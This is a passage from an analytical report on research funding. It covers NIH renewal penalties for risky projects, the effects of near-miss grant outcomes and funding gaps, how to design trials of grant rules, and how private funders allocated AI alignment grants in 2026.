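The study is observational, so it cannot prove that risk-taking lowered renewal rates. A poor paper widens the range of a grant's citations whether it came from a risky project that failed or from careless work, and a panel has good reason not to renew a grant for careless work. By one standard test, though, unrecorded differences between the grants would have to matter more than all the recorded ones to account for the entire penalty.

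The data also cannot separate grants that NIH refused to renew from those whose holders never applied for renewal, as *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay 2023) acknowledges. The later study argues that most holders do apply, because NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015 and a similar share of all grants, 36%, were renewed. But rejected applicants can revise and try again, so the share who eventually succeed should be higher than the success rate of a single application. Since the two rates are close, some holders probably never applied. Researchers who have changed direction may prefer to apply for a new grant on their new subject, which would make the penalty for pivoting look larger than it is.

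### How a small gap compounds

Suppose a funder starts with 100 safe grants and 100 risky ones. In each round, it renews 46% of the safe grants and 37% of the risky ones, which is roughly the gap for extreme outcomes.

| Renewals | Safe grants left | Risky grants left | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One | 46 | 37 | 45% |
| Two | 21 | 14 | 39% |
| Three | 10 | 5 | 34% |

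If equal numbers of safe and risky grants start out, there are two safe grants for every risky one after three renewals. Real renewal rates are not constant. NIH renewed 40% of grants after their first cycle and 52% after later cycles. With the same 9.5-point gap between safe and risky grants centered on those averages, 14% of the safe grants and 8% of the risky ones would survive three renewals, still nearly two to one.

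The calculation assumes that a risky line of work stays risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume this too, since they use one cycle's papers to judge the risk of the next. If researchers become more cautious after a difficult renewal, more of their grants will be renewed than the table shows, but the funder will still lose the risky work.

A researcher can make a similar calculation before she starts. If her chance of renewal is always r, she can expect 1/(1 − r) awards in total, including the first. That is 1.85 awards at a renewal rate of 46% and 1.59 at 37%. Choosing the risky line reduces her expected total by about a quarter of an award, or roughly one year of funding if each grant lasts four years.

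### Whether the penalty is too large

Azoulay and Greenblatt give reasons besides researchers' overconfidence why some penalty for failure may be right. Some failures teach nobody anything, and public funders answer to politicians, who may prefer steady progress to many failures and an occasional triumph.

They argue that the penalty is too large. When a field is new or an investigator has a short record, nobody can predict a project's value well, so the funder has more to learn by letting it continue. Panels should therefore tolerate risk most in those cases, yet they seem to tolerate it least. This argument is persuasive for novel fields, but the evidence there is mixed, because on two of the four measures the penalty was no clearer for highly novel work than for other work.

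Panels may penalise new investigators more for a disappointing grant simply because they know less about them. One disappointing grant is weak evidence against a scientist with 30 years of good work, so even a panel that only wanted to pick the best scientists would mark down the beginner more. This could still harm beginners, because many have to move away from their mentors' subjects to establish their independence, and pivoting is one of the risks that panels seem to penalise.

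The other argument uses a test for discrimination that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a group has to clear a higher bar, its members who succeed should perform better afterwards. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from risky grants more often than papers from less risky ones. This held for all four measures of risk, but for extreme outcomes the relationship reversed once Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for the grant's earlier output.

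However, better average results do not prove that the bar was higher. Suppose a panel's ratings are spread evenly from 40 to 60 for safe projects and from 20 to 80 for risky ones, and the panel applies the same bar to both, renewing every project rated above 50. The renewed safe projects will average 55 and the renewed risky ones 65, because the risky projects' ratings have a wider range. A convincing test would compare projects that only just won renewal, but the public data do not identify them.

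### Who leaves after a narrow loss

It is better to compare researchers close to the funding line, because luck often decides which of them are funded. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared early-career applicants on either side of the line in a Dutch competition. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, those just above it went on to receive more than twice as much funding as those just below. This was partly because the losers stopped competing.

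*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) made a similar comparison among junior scientists who applied for R01s between 1990 and 2005. The 561 who narrowly won and the 623 who narrowly missed did not differ significantly in 11 characteristics such as earlier papers, citations and institution. The winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points.

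Over the first five years, 16.1% of papers by the near-miss applicants who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person, although the near-miss group received $0.29 million less from NIH in those years.

Wang and her colleagues (not the author of the golden-ticket study) suggest that failure strengthened the researchers who stayed. Another possible explanation is that weaker researchers left. To test it, the team removed narrow winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still did better, so the team concluded that these departures could explain only part of the gap.

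An invented example shows why that test may not be enough. Suppose each group has 50 strong scientists, whose papers are hits 20% of the time, and 50 weak ones, whose papers are hits 7% of the time. If 30 winners leave at random, the remaining 70 have a hit rate of 13.5%. If 42 of those who missed leave, all of them weak, the remaining 58 have a hit rate of 18.2%, although nobody has improved. Removing 12 weak winners makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' rate to only 14.8%, because some strong winners have already left.

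*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication with data from six funders in Europe and North America, supports this explanation. Once again, unfunded applicants who later reapplied had higher citation rates than funded ones. But when the researchers included people who never reapplied, funded and unfunded applicants near the funding line had almost the same citation rates. The unfunded applicants who reapplied also tended to have better citation records before their first application. One of the study's reviewers pointed out that the apparent benefit of failure seemed to be due to a single funder, Austria's FWF.

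The exit of weaker researchers now looks like the better explanation, though it may not account for the whole NIH result. Neither study shows that a near miss is good for science. Even if the survivors do excellent work, some of the people who leave would have done excellent work too, and we can't tell from citation rates whether the survivors turned to less novel work, as the ERC's rejected finalists did.

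The replication found a smaller advantage for early winners than the Dutch result might suggest. Overall, 26% of funded early-career applicants later won a larger grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of unfunded ones. Near the funding line, the rates were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage came from winners applying again more often, and reviewers did not clearly favour them. A funder could therefore reduce the advantage by encouraging good applicants who narrowly lost to reapply.

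*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of early-career medical awards in Britain later raised more research income than applicants who lost, but found no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. Among women, however, winners gained more citations and influence than those who lost.

### When the next grant starts late

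Even researchers who win renewal can lose their staff if the money arrives late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked universities' spending records to US tax and earnings data. They compared people in laboratories whose R01 funding lapsed for more than 30 days with those in laboratories whose funding continued.

In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a member would no longer be working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of those extra people appear to have left the country permanently. A laboratory with a second grant can use it to pay salaries for a few months, so gaps favour researchers with several sources of money.

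Staff who leave have usually learned techniques the laboratory needs. If a postdoctoral researcher is the only person who can run a difficult experiment, a two-month funding gap could end that part of the project even though the panel liked it. Unusual methods are probably more vulnerable because fewer people can use them.

Funding gaps have probably become more common. NIH's spending on grants fell about 20% behind the previous year's pace between May and July 2025, according to AAMC, and a government shutdown from 1 October to 11 November then disrupted funding again. The shutdown lasted longer than the 30 days that Tham and colleagues used to define a gap.

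### The American terminations of 2025

In 2025 the US government also ended grants long before their renewal dates. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,291 terminated NIH grants and $2.45 billion in withdrawn funding. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) reported that another 1,534 grants were frozen between February and August. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Ginexi (2026) said that at least 5,468 grants had been terminated or suspended by April 2026, including some that courts had ordered NIH to restore.

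Women and early-career researchers suffered disproportionately. Nobody yet knows how many left science for good, but surveys suggest that many are considering it. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdoctoral researchers shortly after the policy changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* (Shalev, Nowels and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,904 holders of NIH's early-career development awards, and 18% said they were much less likely to continue in research than a year before.

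People often stay in jobs they say they will leave, so these figures are a poor forecast of departures. A Boston Globe survey of 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts offers firmer evidence of lost jobs. A third said they had laid off staff, and more than one in six said they had lost researchers to institutions abroad, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. Grantees with such losses may have been more likely to answer.

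The threat of termination also changes which projects are worth starting. If every grant has a 5% chance of ending early each year, a two-year project has a 90% chance of reaching its end and a six-year project only 74%. Even terminations unrelated to risk therefore push researchers towards work that produces results quickly.

### Choosing how a grant ends

A researcher who cares about keeping her funding should choose the bold project if

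B > dL,

where B is the extra value she expects from it, d is how much it lowers her chance of renewal, and L is what she loses if her grant ends. If d is 9.5 percentage points and losing the grant would cost her laboratory $1 million, the bold project has to be worth at least $95,000 more to her than the safe one. A funder can change d by changing the review, or L by softening the end of the grant.

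Protecting current grantees leaves less money for newcomers. The invented programme renews 17 of every 40 grants. If a renewal costs as much as a new award, the programme can fund only 23 newcomers a year once the pattern is steady. The table compares this with four other designs for five-year grants on the same budget.

| Design | Invented rule | Newcomers a year | Likely effect on bold work |
|---|---|---|---|
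| Fixed end | No renewals | 40 | Removes this funder's renewal penalty, but researchers must soon impress another funder |
| Competitive renewal | 17 in 40 win renewal | 23 | Favours results that arrive before the review |
| Milestone stages | Staff also stop one project in five halfway | 26 | Favours early, measurable progress |
| Lenient first review | 80% pass the first renewal | 17 | Gives most projects ten years |
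| Phase-down | Those refused renewal get two more years at half pay | 21 | Makes refusal less damaging |

Non-renewable grants suit pilot projects and schemes meant to give many people a first chance. They work badly for research that needs a trained team for ten years, unless another funder is willing to take over.

Milestones can repeat the renewal problem inside a single grant. If safe projects pass each annual check 95% of the time and bold ones 88%, then after four checks 81% of the safe projects are still running and 60% of the bold ones. Milestones can work well for ARPA-E because its projects often have technical targets that staff can measure. In exploratory research, a better milestone is an experiment that would show whether the idea can work, with no penalty for the researcher if it can't.

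A lenient first review lowers d when researchers are choosing their direction, but it means the invented programme can fund six fewer newcomers a year. Phase-down funding reduces the number by two, and it gives a rejected researcher time to revise her application before her staff leave. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute uses both, so its results cannot show which matters more. Phase-down funding looks like the better place to start for a funder with a tight budget.

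NIH has long offered some grantees extra years through its R37 awards, but only to applicants whose scores were in the best 2%. Azoulay knows of no rigorous evaluation of these awards and doubts that the scientists best at impressing panels are the ones the system holds back. He suggests giving a random group of R01 holders one to five extra years and telling them at the start. He also suggests telling some grantees at the outset that their renewal applications must not include preliminary data, so that they can plan bolder work without having to prove it early.

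Funders can prevent many gaps in funding by deciding on renewals a year before the money runs out. But the panel then has one less year of results to judge, which hurts slow projects most, so a funder that holds the review earlier should also make the grant longer.

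## Testing whether a grant design works

Funders have little direct evidence about the effects of longer awards or gentler renewals. The Howard Hughes study, for example, could not isolate the effect of longer awards. A trial can isolate the effect of one rule by changing it for a random share of applicants, panels or grants. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) sets out what such a trial would involve. In a published review of the paper, Rachel Heyard, who helped develop the Swiss lottery method, notes that funders have often changed their procedures without a planned experiment.

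### What money does and what a rule does

Whether a grant helps the researcher who wins it is a separate question from whether one way of choosing winners is better than another. A partial lottery can measure the effect of winning, because everyone in the draw has passed the same review and winners and losers differ only by luck. But the draw does not by itself show whether a panel would have chosen better, because no panel chose among the proposals in it. To find out, the funder has to assign some applications at random to a lottery and others to a panel.

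Even then, the output of funded projects can mislead. Suppose the researchers a panel prefers would each publish nine good papers without a grant and ten with one, while the average researcher in a lottery would publish five without one and eight with one. The panel's grantees would publish more, but each panel grant would add only one paper, while each lottery grant would add three. The funder could see this only by tracking all applicants under each method, including those it didn't fund.

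A funder can learn more about selection from a lottery if reviewers score every entry before the draw. The winners are then chosen at random, and the funder can check whether those with higher scores did better.

### The New Zealand trial

*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the lottery for New Zealand's Explorer Grants to measure the effect of winning a grant. It followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (interval 0.79 to 1.43).

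The grants might therefore have cut output by a third or raised it by more than a third. Given the width of the interval, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in papers only if the true increase was at least about two-thirds. Detecting a 20% increase as reliably would have required roughly 720 researchers. Only 86 applications reached the draw in the scheme's first seven years, so recruiting that many would take almost 60 years.

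The follow-up was also short, given that the Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. Losing applicants may have found money elsewhere, which would narrow the gap between them and the winners. Philip Clarke, a member of the team, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford.

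The team is now working with the British Academy, whose lottery is much larger. Three rounds the size of the 2025–26 one would provide over 700 winners and about 1,600 losers. But the Academy's grants are small, so their effects may be hard to detect even with that many people.

### What to settle before a trial starts

Stafford and colleagues advise funders to define the population, the rules under comparison, the outcome, how to summarise the difference, and how to handle events such as an unsuccessful applicant winning money elsewhere. The funder should name its main outcome before it sees the results. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference by luck alone.

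The outcome a funder studies determines what it counts, and therefore its sample size. In an example by Stafford and colleagues, a call receives 100 applications, each with four reviews, and funds ten. That gives 400 reviews for a study of reviewers' consistency, but only ten awards for a study of what projects achieve.

What a funder randomises determines which effects it can measure. If it randomly assigns submitted applications to different rules, it can measure a selection effect but not self-selection, because everyone has already decided to apply. Such a trial would not have detected the growth in applications that followed the British Academy's switch to a lottery. To measure self-selection, a funder has to randomise before researchers decide whether to apply, for example by announcing different rules for different calls. To measure an incentive effect, it can randomly assign different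 terms to winners and tell them at the start.

Randomising whole calls requires a larger sample, because projects in the same call tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of projects in each call and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten projects per call and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 45% more projects.

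### How many projects a trial needs

Suppose 10% of projects produce a top result under the current rule, and the funder wants to detect a rise to 15% under a new one. The number of projects needed under each rule is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The answer is just over 680, or about 690 with a small allowance for projects the funder loses track of.

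| Share of projects with a top result | Projects needed under each rule | Years at 40 awards a year under each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 12% | 3,840 | 96 |
| 10% against 15% | 690 | 17 |
| 10% against 20% | 200 | 5 |
| 10% against 30% | 60 | 1.5 |
| 1% against 2% | 2,320 | 58 |

The invented programme makes 40 awards a year in total, so it would need nearly 35 years to detect a rise from 10% to 15%, plus the time the last projects take to produce results. Rare breakthroughs are even harder to test for, since a programme making 40 awards a year under each rule would need 58 years to confirm even a doubling in their frequency from 1% to 2%.

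A small trial can mislead a funder. If it has 100 projects under each rule, and the new rule truly raises the share that succeed from 10% to 15%, the funder has about one chance in five of finding a significant difference. If it finds none, it would drop a useful rule. If it finds one in the right direction, the estimated gain will be at least nine points, almost twice the real one, and the funder would expect too much of the rule.

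Stafford and colleagues estimate a similar timescale for a British programme that funds trials of medical treatments. Applications good enough to fund would go at random to a lottery or to the usual committee, and the trial would measure how much patients' health eventually improved. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power requires 132 awards under each method, or 1,320 applications in total at a 20% success rate. With 180 applications entering each year, allocation alone would take 7.3 years. (They describe four panels entering 60 each, which would make 240 a year and shorten allocation to 5.5 years.) They allow another ten years for the research to reach patients, so the results would arrive in about year 17.

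They guess that running the trial might cost £1 million, not counting the grants, which the funder would award anyway. If the trial also followed unsuccessful applicants, and only a fifth of applicants win, the average difference per applicant would be a fifth as large, so the trial would need about 3,300 applications under each rule instead of 660.

### Getting an answer sooner

Five programmes that each made 40 awards a year under each rule could together reach 690 per rule in three and a half years. They would have to randomise within each programme, so that differences between funders were not mistaken for effects of the rule. Merle Jacob, another reviewer of the feasibility paper, doubts that many such partnerships are practical, because funders have different powers and jurisdictions. She suggests testing a rule across several of one funder's schemes instead. NIH alone could enrol 1,380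 grants in about six months, since Azoulay and Greenblatt's data contain nearly 2,900 R01 cycles a year on average.

Evaluators can also choose an outcome they can measure sooner. Azoulay proposes giving some NIH panels a form of quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same proposal uses up more of a reviewer's vote credits than the last, so the result reflects how strongly reviewers feel. As soon as the panels finished, NIH could compare how risky their chosen applications were with those chosen by other panels. He also proposes telling some new R01 holders that they need not write annual progress reports, but measuring whether they took more risks would take a full grant cycle.

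Outcomes that can be measured quickly are useful only if they track what the funder cares about. Azoulay acknowledges that his measures of risk still need checking against expert judgement. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) describes a British plan to develop AI-based indicators of novelty, rigour and impact, and to validate them before use. Novelty would be a poor test of golden tickets, because if reviewers use their tickets on unusual proposals, novelty will rise whether or not any of the projects succeed.

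*New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) argues that nobody can adequately judge most reforms at NSF, partly because science has no accepted, rigorous measure of research quality. That is a fair objection to claims that a reform improves science, but a funder can already measure how long decisions take, how many hours applicants spend and who applies.

If neither option is available, a funder can test only for large effects. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes about 200 projects under each rule. A bundle of reforms like HHMI's might produce an effect that large, but one extra year on an ordinary grant probably would not.

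### Other designs and their errors

| Design | What it can show | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across a funding line | What money does for borderline applicants | Applying the result to everyone |
| Two rules on the same proposals | Which proposals the rules treat differently | Missing changes in who applies |
| Simulated lottery | Who would have won a draw | Assuming the same people would apply |
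| Theoretical model | How a rule could change behaviour | Treating the assumptions as findings |
| Matching of existing grantees | Whether outcomes differ between schemes | Mistaking hidden promise for an effect of the scheme |

Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line can estimate the effect of funding on applicants near the line, but it can't show whether another selection rule would have chosen better. Applicants who leave research can distort the comparison, as in the dispute over near misses. The method also depends on staff following the line, so NIH's decision to abandon funding lines will make the method harder to use on new grants.

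When a funder compares two selection rules on the same proposals, the proposals that both rules select don't help show which rule is better. The funder needs to fund and follow only those that one rule selects and the other rejects. This can save a lot of money, because rules often select the same proposals. For example, the bonus for reviewer disagreement that Carson and colleagues tested changed only about 5% of decisions.

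Stafford and colleagues also recommend a "shadow experiment", in which a funder keeps its usual procedure and calculates how a lottery would have distributed the awards. Suppose women lead 40 of 100 fundable proposals and a panel gives them two of its ten awards. A lottery would give them four on average, and two or fewer in about 15% of draws. The funder can make this comparison without changing any awards, but it cannot learn how the proposals its panel rejected would have turned out.

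Theoretical models cost even less, but Stafford and colleagues warn that these may oversimplify funding, especially how applicants and winners react to a lottery. Researchers can also use statistical matching to compare existing grantees, but the method has a poor record in a setting where its results could be checked. Stafford and colleagues report that on social media platforms, even recent methods with billions of data points sometimes failed to identify the real causes of an outcome.

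### What government units were testing in 2026

Britain set up a unit in 2024 to test how the country funds research, work known as *metascience*. UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit* puts the unit's budget at £49 million for 2026–2030 and lists large randomised trials, shadow experiments and tests of AI in grant review among the unit's work.

The unit's clearest early result comes from a trial of *distributed peer review*, in which applicants review one another's proposals. The unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) reports that the method saved about three months and was 53–65% faster than typical UKRI calls. Other calls are a weaker comparison than a randomised group, but a gap that large probably reflects the method. The time saving does not show that applicants choose better projects. The trial also found that reviewers' consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to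 the 0.67 that the standard reliability formula predicts. The government plans to extend the method to all of UKRI's research councils, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

After simulations and trials, the unit was less positive about partial lotteries, judging the evidence too weak to call them a highly effective tool.

In the United States, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposed a metascience unit that would try golden tickets and explore fast grants alongside longer ones. According to the American Institute of Physics, a White House report in July said NSF's technology directorate was already testing golden tickets. In September, NSF's acting director announced experiments with golden tickets, distributed review and new measures of novelty (Stone, 2026, in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). NSF's new Office of Metascience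 promises to publish its experiments and findings, but Wang notes that the golden-ticket proposal included no plan to evaluate outcomes.

IFP suggests that NIH could randomise which panels receive golden tickets and then track the novelty and impact of the projects they fund. Comparing all the projects would be inefficient. If each panel makes ten awards, one of them by ticket, and ticketed projects have a 30% chance of a top result instead of 10%, the panel's overall rate would rise only from 10% to 12%. The trial would then need 3,840 awards from panels with tickets and the same number from panels without. If each panel instead funded both its ticketed proposal and the next one in the ranking, comparing those two groups would take only about 60 projects in each.

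NSF is also letting exceptional researchers request awards of five years or more. In August 2026, it included this option in funding calls worth over $1.5 billion. Researchers who ask for more time will probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of award length. NSF could isolate it by giving the extra years to a random half of the qualified researchers who request them.

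Some researchers doubt that the American office will be a neutral judge. Mary Feeney, a former NSF programme director, wants such an office but says it must be independent, trusted and free of any hidden political agenda (Zhang, 2026, *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*). Berna Devezer of the University of Idaho rejects a central unit because she considers science too complex and varied to optimise from one place (Curry, 2026, *Meta Morsels 4*). Her objection is strongest against a single rule for every field. A trial could report results by field, but detecting an effect in each of five equally sized fields would take about five times as many projects as detecting it across all fields combined.

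In October 2026, NSF and UKRI agreed to work together on metascience and to help build an international network of units that would explore coordinated experiments. Such a network could provide the sample size that a single programme lacks, if its members agree on the outcome to measure and the rules to follow before they start.

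## How alignment research is funded in late 2026

Most grants for AI alignment research come from private donors, not from agencies like NIH and NSF. Private funders can change their rules in weeks, and several did in 2026. A long-standing fund closed, a new funding platform opened, and the largest funder rewrote its approval process. Few of these funders separate alignment from the rest of AI safety, which includes policy, security and training, so most of the sums below cover more than alignment.

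The table draws on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, and on the funders' own announcements. "Unpublished" means that the term appears in neither the bulletin nor the announcements.

| Funder | How proposals arrive | Who decides | Decision time | Size and length | Renewal | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly staff search, plus some open calls | The investigator and usually one other person | Up to 3 months on open calls | $12,000 to $160 million; some large awards last 2–3 years | Common, often for larger sums | Staff reshape plans and recruit founders |
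| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Rolling form, usually followed by an advance grant | 12 part-time evaluators and two funders | 6–8 months | $16,000 to $2 million in 2025; length unpublished | New application, usually new evaluators | Some feedback from evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | Rolling form, or an evaluator's suggestion | Funders, advised by 15 evaluators | About 2 months; the aim is 2–3 weeks | Unpublished | Unpublished | Funders may question applicants |
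| BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants | 15-minute form | BlueDot | 5 days on average | Up to $20,000; length unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Manifund | Public proposal | Individual regrantors and donors | Days | Up to $500,000; length unpublished | Unpublished | Proposals are open to everyone |
| Transformative AI Fund | Rolling form | One full-time head, with advisers | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Usually $10,000 to $150,000; length unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
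| UK Alignment Project | Open call, now closed | Expert reviewers and a board | About 7 months from launch to awards | £50,000 to £1 million; length unpublished | Unpublished | Staff help before and after the award |
| AI Forge (US government) | Abstracts from US universities | Unpublished | Unpublished | About $1.5 million for one year | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Funders publish much more about grant size than about grant length. The lengths they do publish are mostly between six months and three years.

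### Coefficient Giving's search for projects

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's rough 2026 forecasts for 13 funders total about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. Coefficient accounts for more than half of that total.

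*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by a Coefficient grantmaker, describes three sources of grants. Some grants start as applications, which staff often reshape. Others renew support for past grantees, especially those that could grow. The rest start with staff, who decide that an organisation ought to exist, look for a founder and help that person start it. Rockefeller's officers searched for scientists in a similar way in the 1930s. Coefficient has moved towards this third kind of grant because it received no good applications to fill many of the gaps it saw. It closed an open call so that staff had more time for this work.

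In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites would-be founders to put themselves forward. Promising candidates submit a proposal, then attend a short pitch meeting. Coefficient offers $200,000 to $2 million for 9–18 months of exploration, then $2 million to $20 million for 18–36 months, and larger sums after that. A team whose idea is working can ask for the next stage of funding after three months. Software filters out submissions that seem to be written by AI or unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, and Coefficient does not promise to answer the rest.

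Coefficient now makes decisions faster because a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical research group, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

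### How the S-Process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026, and SFF recommended $63 million for 115 grants in that year's main round. SFF divides the money using the *S-Process*, short for "simulation process". Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses nearly the same method for any donor who gives away $100,000 or more a year.

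Each evaluator states how much good the next dollar would do at each project, given what that project has already received. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to project A at 10 and the first dollar to project B at 6, and each value falls by 1 for every $25,000 the project receives. Her money goes to A until A has $100,000, when its next dollar is also worth 6. After that, she splits the rest evenly between the two. With a budget of $200,000, she would give A $150,000 and B $50,000.

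Funders rank evaluators in the same way. A funder gives money to the evaluator she trusts most until additional money would do as much good with the next one. Funders can also choose projects directly. When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

For example, one funder has $10 million and would support a project up to $100,000. Another has $5 million and would support it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone:

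first funder: $100,000 × 10/15 = $66,667

second funder: $100,000 × 5/15 + $50,000 = $83,333.

The second funder pays more, despite having half the money, because it wants the project to grow larger. The rule also gives funders a reason to hide their interest. If the first funder pretended not to care about the project, the second would pay the whole $150,000, and the first would save $66,667 while the project received the same amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that participants can game the system somewhat, but thinks others would notice. He has been an SFF evaluator four times and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, so he knows the process well but has a stake in it.

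The S-Process gives a single enthusiast much more power than averaging scores does. Suppose ten evaluators each direct $1 million, and a project needs $100,000. If nine would give it nothing but the tenth ranks it first, it gets the full $100,000 from her share. A panel that averaged its members' scores would probably have rejected it. Her choice resembles a golden ticket, except that it leaves her $100,000 less for her other favourites, which gives her a reason to be careful. Wang's study of conference papers found little value in support from a single reviewer, but those reviewers had no budget to spend.

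The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results show which group of evaluators recommended each grant, but not individual evaluators' choices. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants recommended by three groups, called tracks, and by a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's values. For 30 of the grants, one track recommended all the money. The Freedom Track's three evaluators recommended $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was an evaluator on a different track, which recommended $46,000 for MIRI. The simulated evaluator directed about 10% of the round's money.

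A grant can fall through even when an evaluator strongly supports it. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's rounds did not go ahead with some grants that evaluators had recommended, and SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. At Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can block another's grant, though Lightcone Commons may refuse to handle the payment.

Evaluators have little time for each application. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators in SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications after a first filter and were expected to work about 30 hours each. Reading everything in that time would leave about nine minutes per application, not much more than the Fast Grants reviewers had. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times the expected hours, and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise.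 It also pays them 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a financial reason to win funders' trust. On a first round of about $45 million, these fees could total $900,000, or an average of $60,000 per evaluator, before any discounts for large donors.

### Grants paid before the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says a full grant round takes six to eight months, so it also lets about 40 trusted people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, make faster "speculation grants". More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already received one of these grants. In 2026, about half of the applications that got past this stage won money in the main round, so persuading one of the 40 may be the harder step.

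Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme but does not require an advance grant for entry. A chosen grantor can pay a project at once, and the next round repays the grantor out of the first money allocated to that project. Suppose the grantor advances $10,000. If the round later allocates $40,000 to the project, the grantor gets $10,000 back and the project receives another $30,000. If the round allocates only $4,000, the grantor recovers $4,000 and the project keeps the original $10,000. If it allocates nothing, the grantor's budget is $10,000 smaller.

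Advance grants let a project start without waiting for a round, and they protect it if the evaluators later turn it down. But repayment also rewards grantors for predicting what the evaluators will like. A grantor whose choices always win can spend the same $100,000 in every round, while one who recovers only half each time has $25,000 left after two rounds. Habryka encourages funders to reduce this incentive by partly repaying grants that were nearly selected and by giving more money to grantors whose choices turn out well.

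Speculation grantors and evaluators sometimes disagree. In SFF's 2025 round, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already received $235,000 in speculation grants, but evaluators recommended only $85,000. Across the round, speculation grants had already paid out $6.15 million of the $34.33 million that evaluators recommended.

### Small grants and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017, researchers without an institution often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. The fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers worked part time, spending most of their week on research or running organisations. They believed this gave them better judgement than full-time grantmakers, who have less contact with the work they fund.

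The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public records show only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026. Its outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that other funders were now making many small grants. Legal difficulties were another reason. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, and these took the charity the most time and exposed it to the most risk. Over time he considered fewer of them, so administrative difficulty influenced which projects he considered, regardless of their quality.

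About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million is going to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million helped start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Oliver Habryka, who managed the old fund, now runs Lightcone Commons, so the platform waived its fees on the transfer. The waiver removes one conflict of interest, but many evaluators will still be judging friends and former colleagues because the field is so small.

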